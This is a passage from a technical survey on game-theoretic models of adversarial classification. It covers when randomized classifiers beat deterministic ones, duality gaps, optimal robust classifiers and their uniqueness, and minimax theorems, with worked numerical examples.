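Later authors have sometimes dropped the penalty when citing the result. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites it for the hard-budget game. The proof does not cover that game, because the attacker there can move points even when doing so has no effect, which can keep the strip from emptying. A year after the original paper, Meunier and colleagues, including Pinot, wrote that its findings depend on how one defines the attacker.

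### A mixture that beats any classifier with a boundary

The second theorem shows that mixing a deterministic classifier h₁ with a second classifier h₂ can give a strictly lower penalized score than using h₁ alone, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture. Here h₂ is the defender's best response to the best attack on h₁ under the mass penalty. For each input, the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. The result holds if α is less than 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

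In the proof, Pinot and colleagues relabel only the strip on the + side of the boundary. In the example with two bell curves, this puts h₂'s boundary at 0.5 instead of 0. The two classifiers disagree only on points between 0 and 0.5, which the mixture labels + with probability α and − otherwise.

The defender gains on two groups of − points. The first is those between 0 and 0.5, which h₁ always misclassified and which are now classified correctly with probability 1 − α. The attacker could make their misclassification certain again by moving them beyond 0.5, but this would raise the probability of an error by only 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ because α > 1 − λ. The second is those that the attacker moves across 0 from the other side, which are now misclassified only with probability α.

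The + points give the attacker nothing extra. The attacker can now move those between 0.5 and 1 to where h₂ misclassifies them, but this succeeds only with probability 1 − α, and the penalty again exceeds the expected gain. Those between 0 and 0.5 are now sometimes misclassified without an attack. However, the attacker was already gaining 1 − λ from each of them, and the condition α > λ ensures that leaving them alone yields no more than that.

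With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, the penalized score falls from 0.294 to 0.288. As α falls towards 0.9, the score approaches 0.281. In the theorem, h₂ is a full best response, which in this example relabels the strips on both sides of the boundary. The proof's calculation does not cover that case, but the resulting mixture also beats h₁ here, scoring 0.289 at α = 0.95.

The condition is stricter under the norm penalty, because the attacker's penalty for a short move is very small. Pinot and colleagues relabel only a part of the strip that lies at least δ from the strip's far edge, so + points beyond the strip must move at least δ to reach the relabeled part. The weight α on h₁ must then be greater than both 1 − λδ and λ(ε − δ). With λ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, α must be more than 0.975.

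The whole gain comes from deterring the attacker. At α = 0.95, the mixture has an error rate of 0.160 without an attack and 0.310 against a hard-budget attacker, both slightly worse than the 0.159 and 0.309 of h₁. The hard-budget result agrees with a theorem by Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023). For two labels and a hard-budget attacker, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* shows how to construct, for any randomized classifier, a deterministic one with no higher worst-case risk.

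Their theorem also limits what one can learn from a drawing that Pinot and colleagues use to motivate mixtures. In the drawing, 8 attacks succeed against a straight boundary, 7 against an adversarially trained classifier, and 6.5 on average against a mixture. The mixture beats the trained classifier, but the count includes no penalty, so by the theorem some other deterministic classifier must do at least as well as the mixture.

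If the penalty is small, randomizing can help the defender only slightly. Suppose the hard-budget game has a pure equilibrium with an error rate of v. Its classifier has a penalized score of at most v, because a penalty can only lower the attacker's payoff. Its attack forces an error of at least v on every classifier and every mixture, and incurs a mass penalty of at most λ, so no mixture can score below v − λ. Randomizing can therefore improve the score by at most λ, or by at most λε under the norm penalty. The theorem rules out an exact pure equilibrium for every positive λ, but the hard-budget equilibrium is still an approximate one, since neither player can gain more than λ by switching.

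### The duality gap and transferable attacks

Pinot and colleagues infer from the missing equilibrium that the game always has a duality gap greater than zero. A missing equilibrium alone does not imply a gap, because a game can also lack an equilibrium when one of the players has no optimal strategy, and Pinot and colleagues do not rule that out. The claim also fails in the example with 70% + points, where an equilibrium exists and the gap is zero.

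The second theorem repairs the argument in many cases. If an optimal deterministic classifier exists and has a boundary with a strip beside it, some mixture has a strictly lower score. Against any attack fixed in advance, at least one classifier in the mixture does as well as the mixture, so an attacker who moves first cannot guarantee more than the mixture's score. The gap is therefore strict, and this argument requires only the defender's optimum to be attained. In the example with two bell curves and λ = 0.1, this gives a gap of at least 0.012. The gap is at most 0.085, because an attacker who moves first can shift both curves inwards and secure 0.309 − 0.1 = 0.209.

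The duality gap can be computed exactly for the three-location data set, with half the data at 0 labelled − and a quarter at each of −1 and 1 labelled +, although the theorems do not apply because it lacks full support. With ε = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best deterministic classifier labels every point − and scores 0.5. The defender can do better by using the classifier with boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2 on a random 10% of inputs and labelling the rest −. Moving a point away from 0 then succeeds 10% of the time, which only offsets the penalty of 0.1. An outer point is misclassified 90% of the time if it stays and every time if it is moved to 0, again with a penalty of 0.1. The attacker's payoff from an outer point is 0.9 either way, so the mixture scores 0.45. An attacker who moves first can secure the same amount by moving all the outer points to 0, which causes an error of 0.5 and incurs a penalty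 of 0.05. The duality gap is therefore 0.05 for a deterministic defender, and it disappears when the defender may randomize.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players may randomize. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, proved that if the defender may use any randomized classifier, the gap is zero for a wide range of movement penalties. Their conditions allow both penalties discussed here, combined with a hard limit on distance.

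Pinot and colleagues use the gap to argue that there is "no free lunch for transferable attacks", which are attacks that work on many classifiers and not just the one they were built for. An attacker who does not know the target has to commit first, and because the gap is strict, this attacker can guarantee less than one who tailors the attack to the target. They also write that an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any of them, but their proof does not establish this. The first theorem shows that an attack is never optimal against the defender's best response to it, provided that this response has a strip beside its boundary. It does not rule out that the same attack is optimal against some other, weaker classifier.

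### When people pay to change their own features

Deterrence also matters in strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a better decision from an organization such as a bank or a university. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies a version in which the organization publishes a classifier f that outputs 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x then presents the features z that maximize f(z) − c(x, z), where c is the cost of the change. If the organization randomizes, it publishes a probability distribution over classifiers and draws a new one for each person, who has to maximize the expected value of f(z) − c(x, z).

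Geary and Gouk state that randomizing gives a strictly lower error rate than any deterministic classifier under two conditions. The best deterministic classifier must make some errors, and there must be two equally good ones to which people's best responses always differ. They consider both conditions realistic. Features rarely determine the right decision completely, and if several features carry the same information, two optimal classifiers may rely on different ones. Earlier results of this kind covered only linear classifiers with one or two features.

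Suppose everyone has the feature value 0 and nobody is qualified. One classifier accepts only people at 1, the other accepts only people at −1, and moving to either point carries a penalty of 1.5. Rejection is worth −1 to a person and acceptance is worth 1. If the organization publishes either classifier, everyone moves, because acceptance gains them 2, and the error rate is 1. If it flips a fair coin for each person to choose the classifier, moving raises the expected value by only 1, so nobody moves and the error rate falls to 0.

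The effect reverses if everyone at 0 is qualified. Either classifier alone then makes no errors, because people move and get in. With the fair coin, they all stay at 0 and are rejected. An uneven coin does not help either, because people move only if one classifier has a probability of more than 3/4, and the organization then wrongly rejects them whenever it draws the other. If we add a small group elsewhere for whom moving is never worthwhile, half of them qualified and all rejected by both classifiers, the best deterministic classifier makes some errors. Both of the stated conditions then hold, but randomizing still does not help.

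The theorem therefore needs a further assumption. Its proof treats people's best response as the one that causes the most errors, as in a zero-sum game. In strategic classification this is true of unqualified people, but a qualified person who moves in order to be accepted prevents an error.

Randomizing also means that two people with identical features can get different decisions. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines classifiers that draw their acceptance threshold at random, with a fixed threshold as a special case. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may limit randomized decisions in some areas.

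## A hard-budget attacker and two labels: an optimal deterministic classifier exists

By contrast, Pydi and Jog proved that without a penalty, the game between a deterministic defender and a hard-budget attacker always has a pure equilibrium when there are two labels and the inputs lie in Euclidean space. The classifier in that equilibrium has the lowest worst-case risk of all deterministic classifiers, and no mixture has a lower one. The two labels may overlap in any way, but the defender must be free to label any measurable region of the input space +.

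### The infinity-Wasserstein ball

Pydi and Jog's attacker chooses a distribution of moved inputs for each label. Pydi and Jog use couplings to define which distributions a budget of ε allows. A coupling of two distributions μ and μ′ is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows μ and x′ follows μ′. It specifies how much of the mass at each x goes to each x′, so it describes a way to turn μ into μ′.

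The infinity-Wasserstein distance between μ and μ′ is the length of the longest move in the plan that keeps its longest move as short as possible. Moves with probability zero do not count. The infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around μ contains every distribution within distance ε of μ. These are exactly the distributions an attacker can produce by moving no point further than ε.

Other Wasserstein distances average over the moves. Suppose all the data is at 0 and an attacker moves 1% of it to 10. The average distance moved is 0.1, but the infinity-Wasserstein distance is 10. A budget of 0.1 on the average distance would allow this attack, but a hard budget of 0.1 rules it out.

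Against a fixed classifier, an attacker who can choose any distribution in the ball does no better than one who moves each point to its worst location. Let A be the region that the classifier labels +, and let μ be the distribution of the − inputs. Any mass that ends up in A must start within ε of A, so the attacker can place at most μ(A^ε) of the mass in A, where A^ε is the ε-expansion of A. The attacker reaches this bound by moving each point of A^ε to a point of A within ε of it. The same argument applies to the + inputs and the region labelled −.

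Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the + and − inputs, and let r(A, P₊′, P₋′) be the error rate after the attacker has replaced them with P₊′ and P₋′. In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog's minimax theorem gives

max over (P₊′, P₋′) of ( min over A of r ) = min over A of ( max over (P₊′, P₋′) of r ),

where P₊′ and P₋′ range over the balls of radius ε around P₊ and P₋. Both players therefore have optimal strategies, which form a pure equilibrium.

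### A formula for the lowest worst-case risk

Suppose half the data has each label. A coupling of P₊ and P₋ pairs every + input with a − input. Let D be the smallest share of pairs that must be more than 2ε apart, however one chooses the pairing. Then

lowest worst-case risk = (1 − D)/2.

If ε is 0, D is the total variation distance between the input distributions of the two labels, which measures how little they overlap. The formula then gives the lowest ordinary error rate. If every + input can be paired with a − input within 2ε, D is 0 and no classifier does better than a coin flip.

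To see that no classifier has a lower risk, take a pairing in which a share D of the pairs have members more than 2ε apart. The attacker moves both members of every other pair to the midpoint between them, which is at most ε from each. As with the pictures of a cat and a dog, a deterministic classifier gets one of the two wrong, so its error rate is at least (1 − D)/2. This attack does not depend on the classifier, so the attacker can use it even when moving first.

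The defender's half of the argument relies on a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965:

D = sup over regions B of [ P₊(B) − P₋(B^2ε) ],

where B^2ε is the set of points within 2ε of B. If B contains 70% of the + inputs but only 30% of the − inputs lie within 2ε of it, at least 40% of the + inputs cannot have a close partner. By Strassen's theorem, shortages of this kind are the only obstacle to pairing.

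Suppose a region B attains the supremum. The defender answers + at every point within ε of B and − everywhere else. A + input in B is then safe, because the classifier answers + everywhere the attacker can move it. A − input is vulnerable only if it lies within 2ε of B. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

½(1 − P₊(B)) + ½P₋(B^2ε) = (1 − D)/2.

This matches the error that the attacker can force by moving first, so the duality gap is zero.

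Pydi and Jog extend an older version of the formula to labels with unequal shares. In their version, the lowest worst-case risk is the largest mass, as a share of all the data, that we can take from each label and pair so that the two inputs in each pair are within 2ε of each other. In the earlier example with 70% + inputs and 30% − inputs, the + inputs are denser at every point, so we can pair every − input with a + input at the same location. The lowest worst-case risk is therefore 0.3 for any budget.

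The formula requires any two points to have a midpoint, as they do in Euclidean space. Suppose a space has only two points, one unit apart, with all the + inputs at one and all the − inputs at the other. If ε = 1/2, the attacker cannot move any input, so a classifier can be perfect, but the formula gives a risk of 1/2. Pydi and Jog state the formula for a class of spaces that includes this one, so their statement is too broad, though their minimax theorems for general spaces do assume midpoints.

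### The two bell curves again

In the example with two bell curves of means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the hard-budget attacker with ε = 0.5 shifts both curves inwards, the boundary stays at 0, and the error rate is 0.309. The formula gives the same number. If B is the region from 0.5 upwards, it contains 0.6915 of the + inputs, and 0.3085 of the − inputs lie within 2ε = 1 of it, so D is 0.383 and (1 − D)/2 is 0.309. Expanding B by 0.5 gives the region from 0 upwards, which the optimal classifier labels +. The attacker's shift also gives the pairing, because the shifted curves overlap in 0.617 of their mass and two inputs that coincide after the shift were exactly 1 apart before it.

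The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Budget ε | D | Lowest worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.197 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The boundary at 0 is optimal in every row, so in this example the most robust classifier is also the most accurate one without an attack. In other cases the two can differ. Suppose that both curves are centred on 0, with standard deviation 1 for + and 2 for −, and that each label makes up half the data. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that the optimal classifier answers + between −b and b, and gives a formula for b. Without an attacker, b is 1.36. With ε = 0.5, it is 2.35, because the defender has to protect the + inputs near the edge. Under this attack, the narrower region has a worst-case risk of 0.519, which is worse than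 giving every input the same label. The wider region lowers that risk to 0.455, but it raises the error without an attack from 0.339 to 0.389.

### From approximate to exact equilibria

Strassen's theorem guarantees regions that come arbitrarily close to the supremum, but not one that attains it, so Pydi and Jog's theorems for more general spaces guarantee only approximate equilibria. They guarantee that the attacker has an optimal pair of distributions only when the labels have equal shares.

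Pydi and Jog first prove Strassen's theorem for unequal shares for data at finitely many points, where finding the largest pairing is a linear program. The dual program assigns each input a value from 0 to 1. The values of a + input and a − input within 2ε of each other must add up to at least 1, and the program minimizes the sum of each input's value times its mass. Some optimal solution uses only the values 0 and 1. If B is the set of + inputs with value 0, every − input within 2ε of B must have value 1, so the minimum is the mass of the + inputs outside B plus the mass of the − inputs within 2ε of B. The same sum bounds the defender's worst-case risk. For continuous data, they approximate the distributions with finite ones and show that a subsequence of the optimal pairings converges to an optimal pairing of the original data.

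In Euclidean space they take a different route, through Choquet capacities, which are set functions that behave like probabilities but need not add up. Let v(A) = μ(A^ε), the largest probability that the attacker can put into A. If A and B are disjoint but a point lies within ε of both, that point counts towards v(A) and v(B) but only once towards v(A ∪ B). Pydi and Jog prove that v is "2-alternating":

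v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

The inequality holds because the expansion of A ∪ B is the union of the expansions of A and B, while the expansion of A ∩ B lies inside their intersection.

In 1973, Peter Huber and Volker Strassen studied how to test one hypothesis against another when each is a set of distributions. If, for each set, the largest probability that any of its distributions gives each event defines a 2-alternating capacity, there is a least favourable pair of distributions, one from each set. Some test is optimal for this pair and does no worse on any other pair. In the classification game, the sets are the two infinity-Wasserstein balls, the least favourable pair is the attacker's optimal strategy, and the test is the optimal classifier.

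Pydi and Jog state this theorem without requiring the data to have a density. But they let the defender use any Lebesgue measurable region, and a distribution without a density may not assign a probability to every such region. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) therefore restates the theorem with the assumption that both labels have densities. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) proves it without this assumption and shows that the optimal region can be a Borel set, so the theorem also covers data concentrated at a few points, such as the three-location data set.

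### Why a small penalty removes the equilibrium but leaves only a small gap

Pinot and colleagues objected that the hard-budget attacker makes useless moves. With the two bell curves, 85% of its moves are useless, but they still affect the defender's best response. When the + inputs between 0 and 0.5 cross the boundary, the + inputs between 0.5 and 1 take their place. The region just to the right of 0 still holds more + inputs than − inputs, so the defender has no reason to relabel it. A penalized attacker, however small λ is, doesn't move the + inputs between 0.5 and 1. The region then loses all its + inputs, which gives the defender a reason to relabel it, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

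The duality gap of the penalized game is nevertheless small, because the hard-budget attack loses at most λ to the mass penalty, as in the earlier bound on what randomizing can gain. If the penalized and hard-budget games have the same strategy sets, and the hard-budget game has no gap and has value v, then

v − λ ≤ penalized sup-inf ≤ penalized inf-sup ≤ v,

and the gap is at most λ. Under the norm penalty, it is at most λε.

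Pinot and colleagues require the attacker to use one function per label, so their strategy sets differ slightly from those of Pydi and Jog. The difference does not matter when both labels have densities and the distance is ℓ2. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) cite a theorem from optimal transport which implies that one function per label can then produce the optimal attack. For such data, the defender also loses nothing by having to use a continuous score, because the signed distance to the edge of the optimal region is a continuous score and the edge itself does not affect the risk. The bound therefore also holds for the game of Pinot and colleagues.

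If some optimal hard-budget attack moves only a share m of the data, the mass penalty is λm, so the bound tightens to λm. In the three-location data set, the attacker only has to move the outer points to 0, so m is 1/2. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.05, which equals the gap in that game.

### One attack for every optimal classifier

The hard-budget equilibrium also implies that a single transferable attack is a best response to every optimal classifier. Let a be an optimal attack for an attacker who moves first, and let h be any optimal classifier. The attack a guarantees an error of at least v against every classifier, and no attack causes an error above v against h. So a causes an error of exactly v against h, which makes it a best response to h.

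Frank and Niles-Weed prove the same property for a wide range of losses used in training. They suggest it may explain why adversarial examples built for one network often fool another, because the best attack depends on the data and not on a particular model. This explanation works best for networks whose risk is close to the optimum. The inward shift of the two bell curves achieves an error of 0.350 against the striped classifier h₂ from the penalized example, but an attack tailored to h₂ achieves 0.500. Frank and Niles-Weed also note that computing such an optimal attack is an open problem.

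### A direct proof that an optimal classifier exists

Awasthi and colleagues prove, without using the attacker's side of the game, that an optimal classifier exists. They start with a sequence of classifiers whose worst-case risks approach the infimum, and look for a limit. This is difficult because a sequence of classifiers may not have a limit. The striped classifiers described earlier, for example, do not converge to any classifier as their stripes get narrower.

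Awasthi and colleagues solve this by following the ε-expansions of the regions. Every point of an expansion belongs to a ball of radius ε that lies inside the expansion, so an expansion cannot contain arbitrarily thin stripes. They use this to show that some subsequence of the expansions converges, except on a set of volume zero. They then prove that it is optimal to assign + to exactly the points that belong to infinitely many of the original regions in the subsequence. The proof works for every norm if at least one label has a density. The conference version of the paper did not state this condition.

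Awasthi and colleagues also show that the defender can choose an optimal + region in which every point lies in some ball of radius ε that is entirely labelled +. Where a part of the region is too thin to contain such a ball, the attacker can push every + input there out of the region and can push − inputs into that part. Relabelling these thin parts as − therefore never raises the worst-case risk. The paper leaves open whether an optimal classifier exists when the attacker rotates the input or rescales its coordinates instead of moving it a limited distance.

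### Uniqueness

There may be several optimal classifiers. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. 75% of the inputs to the left of 0 are labelled −, and 75% of those to the right are labelled +. For any ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε is optimal. Moving the boundary slightly to the right exposes some + inputs at a distance ε to its right but protects as many − inputs at a distance ε to its left, so the worst-case risk stays at 1/4 + 3ε/4.

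With ε = 0.2, boundaries at 0 and at 0.2 both have a worst-case risk of 0.40, but without an attack their error rates are 0.25 and 0.30, respectively. A defender who considers only the worst-case risk could therefore choose the boundary at 0.2 and lose accuracy without gaining robustness.

In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. With an attacker, even such a small difference can matter. Suppose one classifier always answers −, and another answers + at a single point and − everywhere else. That point may have probability zero, but the attacker can move every − input within ε of it to that point, where the second classifier gets it wrong. Frank therefore calls the optimal classifier "unique up to degeneracy" if, for any two optimal + regions, every region that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also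 optimal.

The intersection and union of two optimal regions are always optimal too. By the 2-alternating inequality, their worst-case risks add up to no more than those of the original two regions, and neither can be below the minimum.

Classifiers that are equivalent in this sense can still differ in accuracy. In another of Frank's examples, the − inputs are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4 and make up 10% of the data, while the + inputs cover the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With ε = 1/8, always answering + is optimal, with a risk of 0.10. The defender can relabel any part of the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 as − without changing this risk, because the attacker can move the − inputs out of the stretch but cannot move + inputs into it. When there is no attack, relabelling the whole stretch lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.05. Frank puts the improvement at almost 0.2, but this cannot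 be right because only 10% of the data is −.

Frank shows that when the data has a density, the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves the two labels equally likely only on a set of probability zero. With the two bell curves and ε below 1, the shifted curves cross only at 0, so the classifier with its boundary there is the unique optimum. At ε = 1 the shifted curves coincide, so every classifier with a single boundary and + on its right has a risk of 1/2, as do both constant classifiers. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) connects this kind of uniqueness to whether training with a convex loss leads to an optimal classifier.

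For inputs on a line, Frank also gives a procedure for finding the optimal classifiers. If the densities are continuous, a boundary at a with + on its right can be optimal only if the density of + inputs at a + ε equals the density of − inputs at a − ε, with each density weighted by its label's share of the data. The procedure is to solve this equation and its mirror image for boundaries with + on the left, form every combination of intervals longer than 2ε with the solutions as endpoints, and compare the worst-case risks of the resulting classifiers. Frank leaves open a fuller account of uniqueness in higher dimensions.

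## Letting both players randomize

Meunier and colleagues proved that the hard-budget game has no duality gap when both players may randomize, whatever family of classifiers the defender can use. Earlier work had mostly studied games with finitely many strategies, where von Neumann's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium.

### When the defender draws the classifier

A defender who uses a mixture draws a classifier for each input after the attacker has moved it. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw. For a mixture q, the worst-case risk is therefore

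R(q) = E[ sup of P(h(x′) ≠ y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ],

where P is the probability over the draw of h from q. If the attacker saw the draw before moving the input, the risk would be the average of the individual risks R(h), and an average is never below its smallest term. Randomizing can therefore help only while the draw is secret. The formula also assumes that the attacker has a single try. An attack that fails half the time will succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 0.999 if the defender draws afresh each time.

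The attacker randomizes by moving copies of the same input to different points. This helps only if the attacker has to commit first, as is also the case against a single known classifier.

### Computing an equilibrium for finitely many classifiers

In a finite game, the defender can find the best mixture by linear programming. The program chooses the probabilities q(h) and a number v, and makes v as small as possible subject to

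sum over h of q(h)·r(h, a) ≤ v for every attack a.

In the ImageNet game of Fenaux and colleagues, suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability q. The two constraints are 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) ≤ v and 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) ≤ v. Both hold with equality at q = 0.2153, which gives a game value of 36.07.

In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) studied an attacker who faces n known classifiers and adds a small perturbation to one input. There are infinitely many perturbations, but with k labels they can lead to at most kⁿ combinations of predictions. Perturbations that lead to the same combination are interchangeable, so the game is effectively finite.

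Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, so Perdomo and Singer use the multiplicative weights algorithm. The defender starts by giving every classifier equal probability. In each round, the attacker plays a best response to the current probabilities, and the defender then reduces the weight of every classifier that made an error. At the end, the attacker picks one of the perturbations from the rounds at random, and the defender uses the average of its probabilities across the rounds. The number of rounds needed to get within δ of the game's value grows only as (ln n)/δ².

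Suppose one perturbation fools only the first of two classifiers, another fools only the second, and a classifier's weight is halved each time it makes an error. The attacker fools the first classifier, which changes the defender's probabilities from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker then fools the second, which brings them back to 1/2 each, and the cycle repeats. The attacker uses each perturbation half the time, which is optimal. The defender's average probabilities are 5/12 and 7/12, which allow an error of 7/12 instead of the optimal 1/2. Reducing the weights by less after each error brings the average closer to 1/2.

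Computing the attacker's best response is the difficult step. Perdomo and Singer show that it takes polynomial time for a fixed number of linear classifiers but is NP-hard when the number can grow. Meunier and colleagues explain the hardness by showing that finding the direction that fools the most linear classifiers is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a data set, a known NP-hard problem. Perdomo and Singer therefore also use gradient descent on a smoother loss. For linear classifiers, this finds a near-optimal perturbation if some perturbation within the budget fools all of them.

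They tested the method on five linear classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on five pretrained ImageNet networks. The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, that any of the five classifiers retained under each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack built for one classifier | 100 | 99 |
| Attack on the average of the five | 55 | 55 |
| One perturbation, best response to equal probabilities | 30 | 36 |
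| Multiplicative weights, exact best responses | 16.8 | – |
| Multiplicative weights, gradient descent | 52 | 24.2 |

An attack on one classifier barely affected at least one of the others. Randomizing over perturbations lowered the accuracy on MNIST from 30% to 16.8%, but only with exact best responses. With gradient descent, multiplicative weights did worse on MNIST than a single exact best response. Perdomo and Singer chose a perturbation budget too small to fool all five classifiers at once on some digits, so the guarantee for gradient descent did not apply.

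Perdomo and Singer solve a separate game for each input and say that this loses no generality. That is true if the defender can choose different probabilities for each input, but a mixture uses the same probabilities for all inputs. Suppose there are two inputs, and on the first the attacker can fool either of two classifiers but not both, while on the second it can fool only classifier 1. If the attacker solves each input separately, it fools each classifier half the time on the first input, so classifier 2's average error is only 1/4. The attacker does better by always fooling classifier 2 on the first input and classifier 1 on the second, which gives both classifiers an average error of 1/2.

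Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a single mixture of classifiers for a whole data set. In each round it attacks the current mixture, measures each classifier's error on the attacked data, and shifts probability away from the classifiers with more errors. With L classifiers, the best mixture found in T rounds has a worst-case risk within 2√(L/T) + 2δ of the optimum, where δ bounds the inaccuracy of the attacks. For five classifiers and exact attacks, 50,000 rounds guarantee a risk within 0.02 of the optimum. They tried the algorithm on ten linear classifiers, with the − inputs clustered around the origin and the + inputs in two clusters, three units to either side. The mixture had a lower worst-case risk than the best single classifier only for budgets above 2.

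### Spam filters and intrusion detection

Work on spam and malware had already asked how a defender should randomize. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, considered a defender with two classifiers and an attacker who tries to reconstruct the defender's rule from its past decisions. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the classifiers' ordinary error rates, with ε₂ the lower, and let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the defender uses the first with probability p, the attacker's best reconstruction is wrong on a share Δ·min(p, 1 − p) of the inputs. The defender maximizes

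β·Δ·min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β)·(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂),

where β is the weight on misleading the attacker. This is a straight line in p up to 1/2 and never rises after that, so the maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1/2. The defender either uses the better classifier all the time or flips a fair coin. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.05 and Δ = 0.12, the coin is better when β is above 0.294.

They found the same pattern when they modelled the attacks themselves. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input that fools one classifier, and that input also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)Δ if it targets the first classifier and 1 − pΔ if it targets the second. The larger of these is lowest at p = 1/2, as in matching pennies, but even then the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 0.94 in the example. More accurate classifiers disagree less, which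 makes a targeted attack more likely to succeed. Vorobeychik and Li treat this result as a limitation of looking only at targeted attacks, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. Randomizing does little to prevent such an attack, and it raises the error rate on inputs the attack does not affect. Randomizing can still be better in some cases, for example when choosing each classifier with equal probability would lead the attacker to target the one that is harder to manipulate.

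The choice between a fair coin and no coin is specific to these models. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio usually find uneven probabilities. Their defender sees the behaviour of someone who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user. The attacker chooses a behaviour v from a finite list, gains a reward R(v), and loses c if the defender flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also incurs a penalty for false alarms. This penalty means the game is not zero-sum, but the attacker's choice does not affect it, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best responses.

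In a simple example, an attacker can choose between two behaviours, which earn it rewards of 1 and 2. Normal users choose the second behaviour 20% of the time, and one person in three is an attacker. Detection costs the attacker 4, and a false alarm costs the defender 4. No pure equilibrium exists. If the defender flags nothing, the attacker always chooses the second behaviour. The defender then flags that behaviour, and the attacker switches to the first. At equilibrium, the defender flags the second behaviour with probability 1/4, which lowers the attacker's expected payoff from it to 2 − 4/4 = 1, the same as for the first. The attacker chooses the second behaviour 40% of the time, so the defender's expected gain from flagging it equals the expected cost of false alarms.

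In general, the defender only needs classifiers that flag every behaviour with a reward above some threshold. With m behaviours, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from 2ᵐ to m + 1. The attacker chooses among the behaviours that the defender sometimes flags in the same proportions as normal users do. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that attackers keep the reward even when the defender detects them. They note that this assumption fits malicious apps, which earn money before anyone removes them, but not spam emails that a filter blocks before anyone reads them.

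### Why randomizing within a family of distributions is not enough

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let both players randomize over infinitely many strategies. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, such as its mean and variance, and draws a strategy from it. The game need not be zero-sum and may have no equilibrium. Randomizing usually makes a strategy set convex, but a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal, so a player restricted to normal distributions may not be able to mix two strategies. Rota Bulò and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium only when the sets of parameters are compact and convex, and each player's expected cost is continuous in all the parameters and quasi-convex in the player's own.

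### The theorem of Meunier and colleagues

Meunier and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the defender use any probability distribution over its classifiers and the attacker use any distribution of moved inputs within the budget. The data may have any number of labels. In the proof, they check each condition of Fan's minimax theorem.

The set of attacks is convex because the attacker can combine two attacks by flipping a coin for each input to decide which one to follow. The set is also compact. Some bounded region contains 99% of the data, and after any attack, at least 99% of the data is still within ε of that region. The same holds for any percentage below 100, so no sequence of attacks can move a fixed share of the data arbitrarily far away. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of attacks therefore has a subsequence that converges. The limit is also a valid attack, because a limit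 of moves no longer than ε is no longer than ε. The argument requires closed balls in the input space to be compact, as they are in Euclidean space.

The payoff r(q, a) is the average loss over the defender's draw and the attacked data. It is linear in each player's strategy, so a mixture that uses q₁ 30% of the time and q₂ the rest of the time has exactly the corresponding average of their payoffs against every attack. This gives Fan's condition for both players. The loss is upper semicontinuous in the input because a score of 0 counts as an error, and averaging preserves this property, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the attack. Fan's theorem needs compactness for only one player, so the defender's set can be any convex set. The result is

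inf over q of ( max over a of r(q, a) ) = max over a of ( inf over q of r(q, a) ).

The attacker therefore always has an optimal strategy, and can guarantee the value of the game without knowing the defender's mixture. The defender can get arbitrarily close to that value, but may have no mixture that reaches it.

An optimal mixture exists if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in those parameters. Finite families always meet both conditions, so they have an exact equilibrium. But the 0-1 loss is not always lower semicontinuous, as in the earlier example with the score x − t, and then there may be no optimal mixture.

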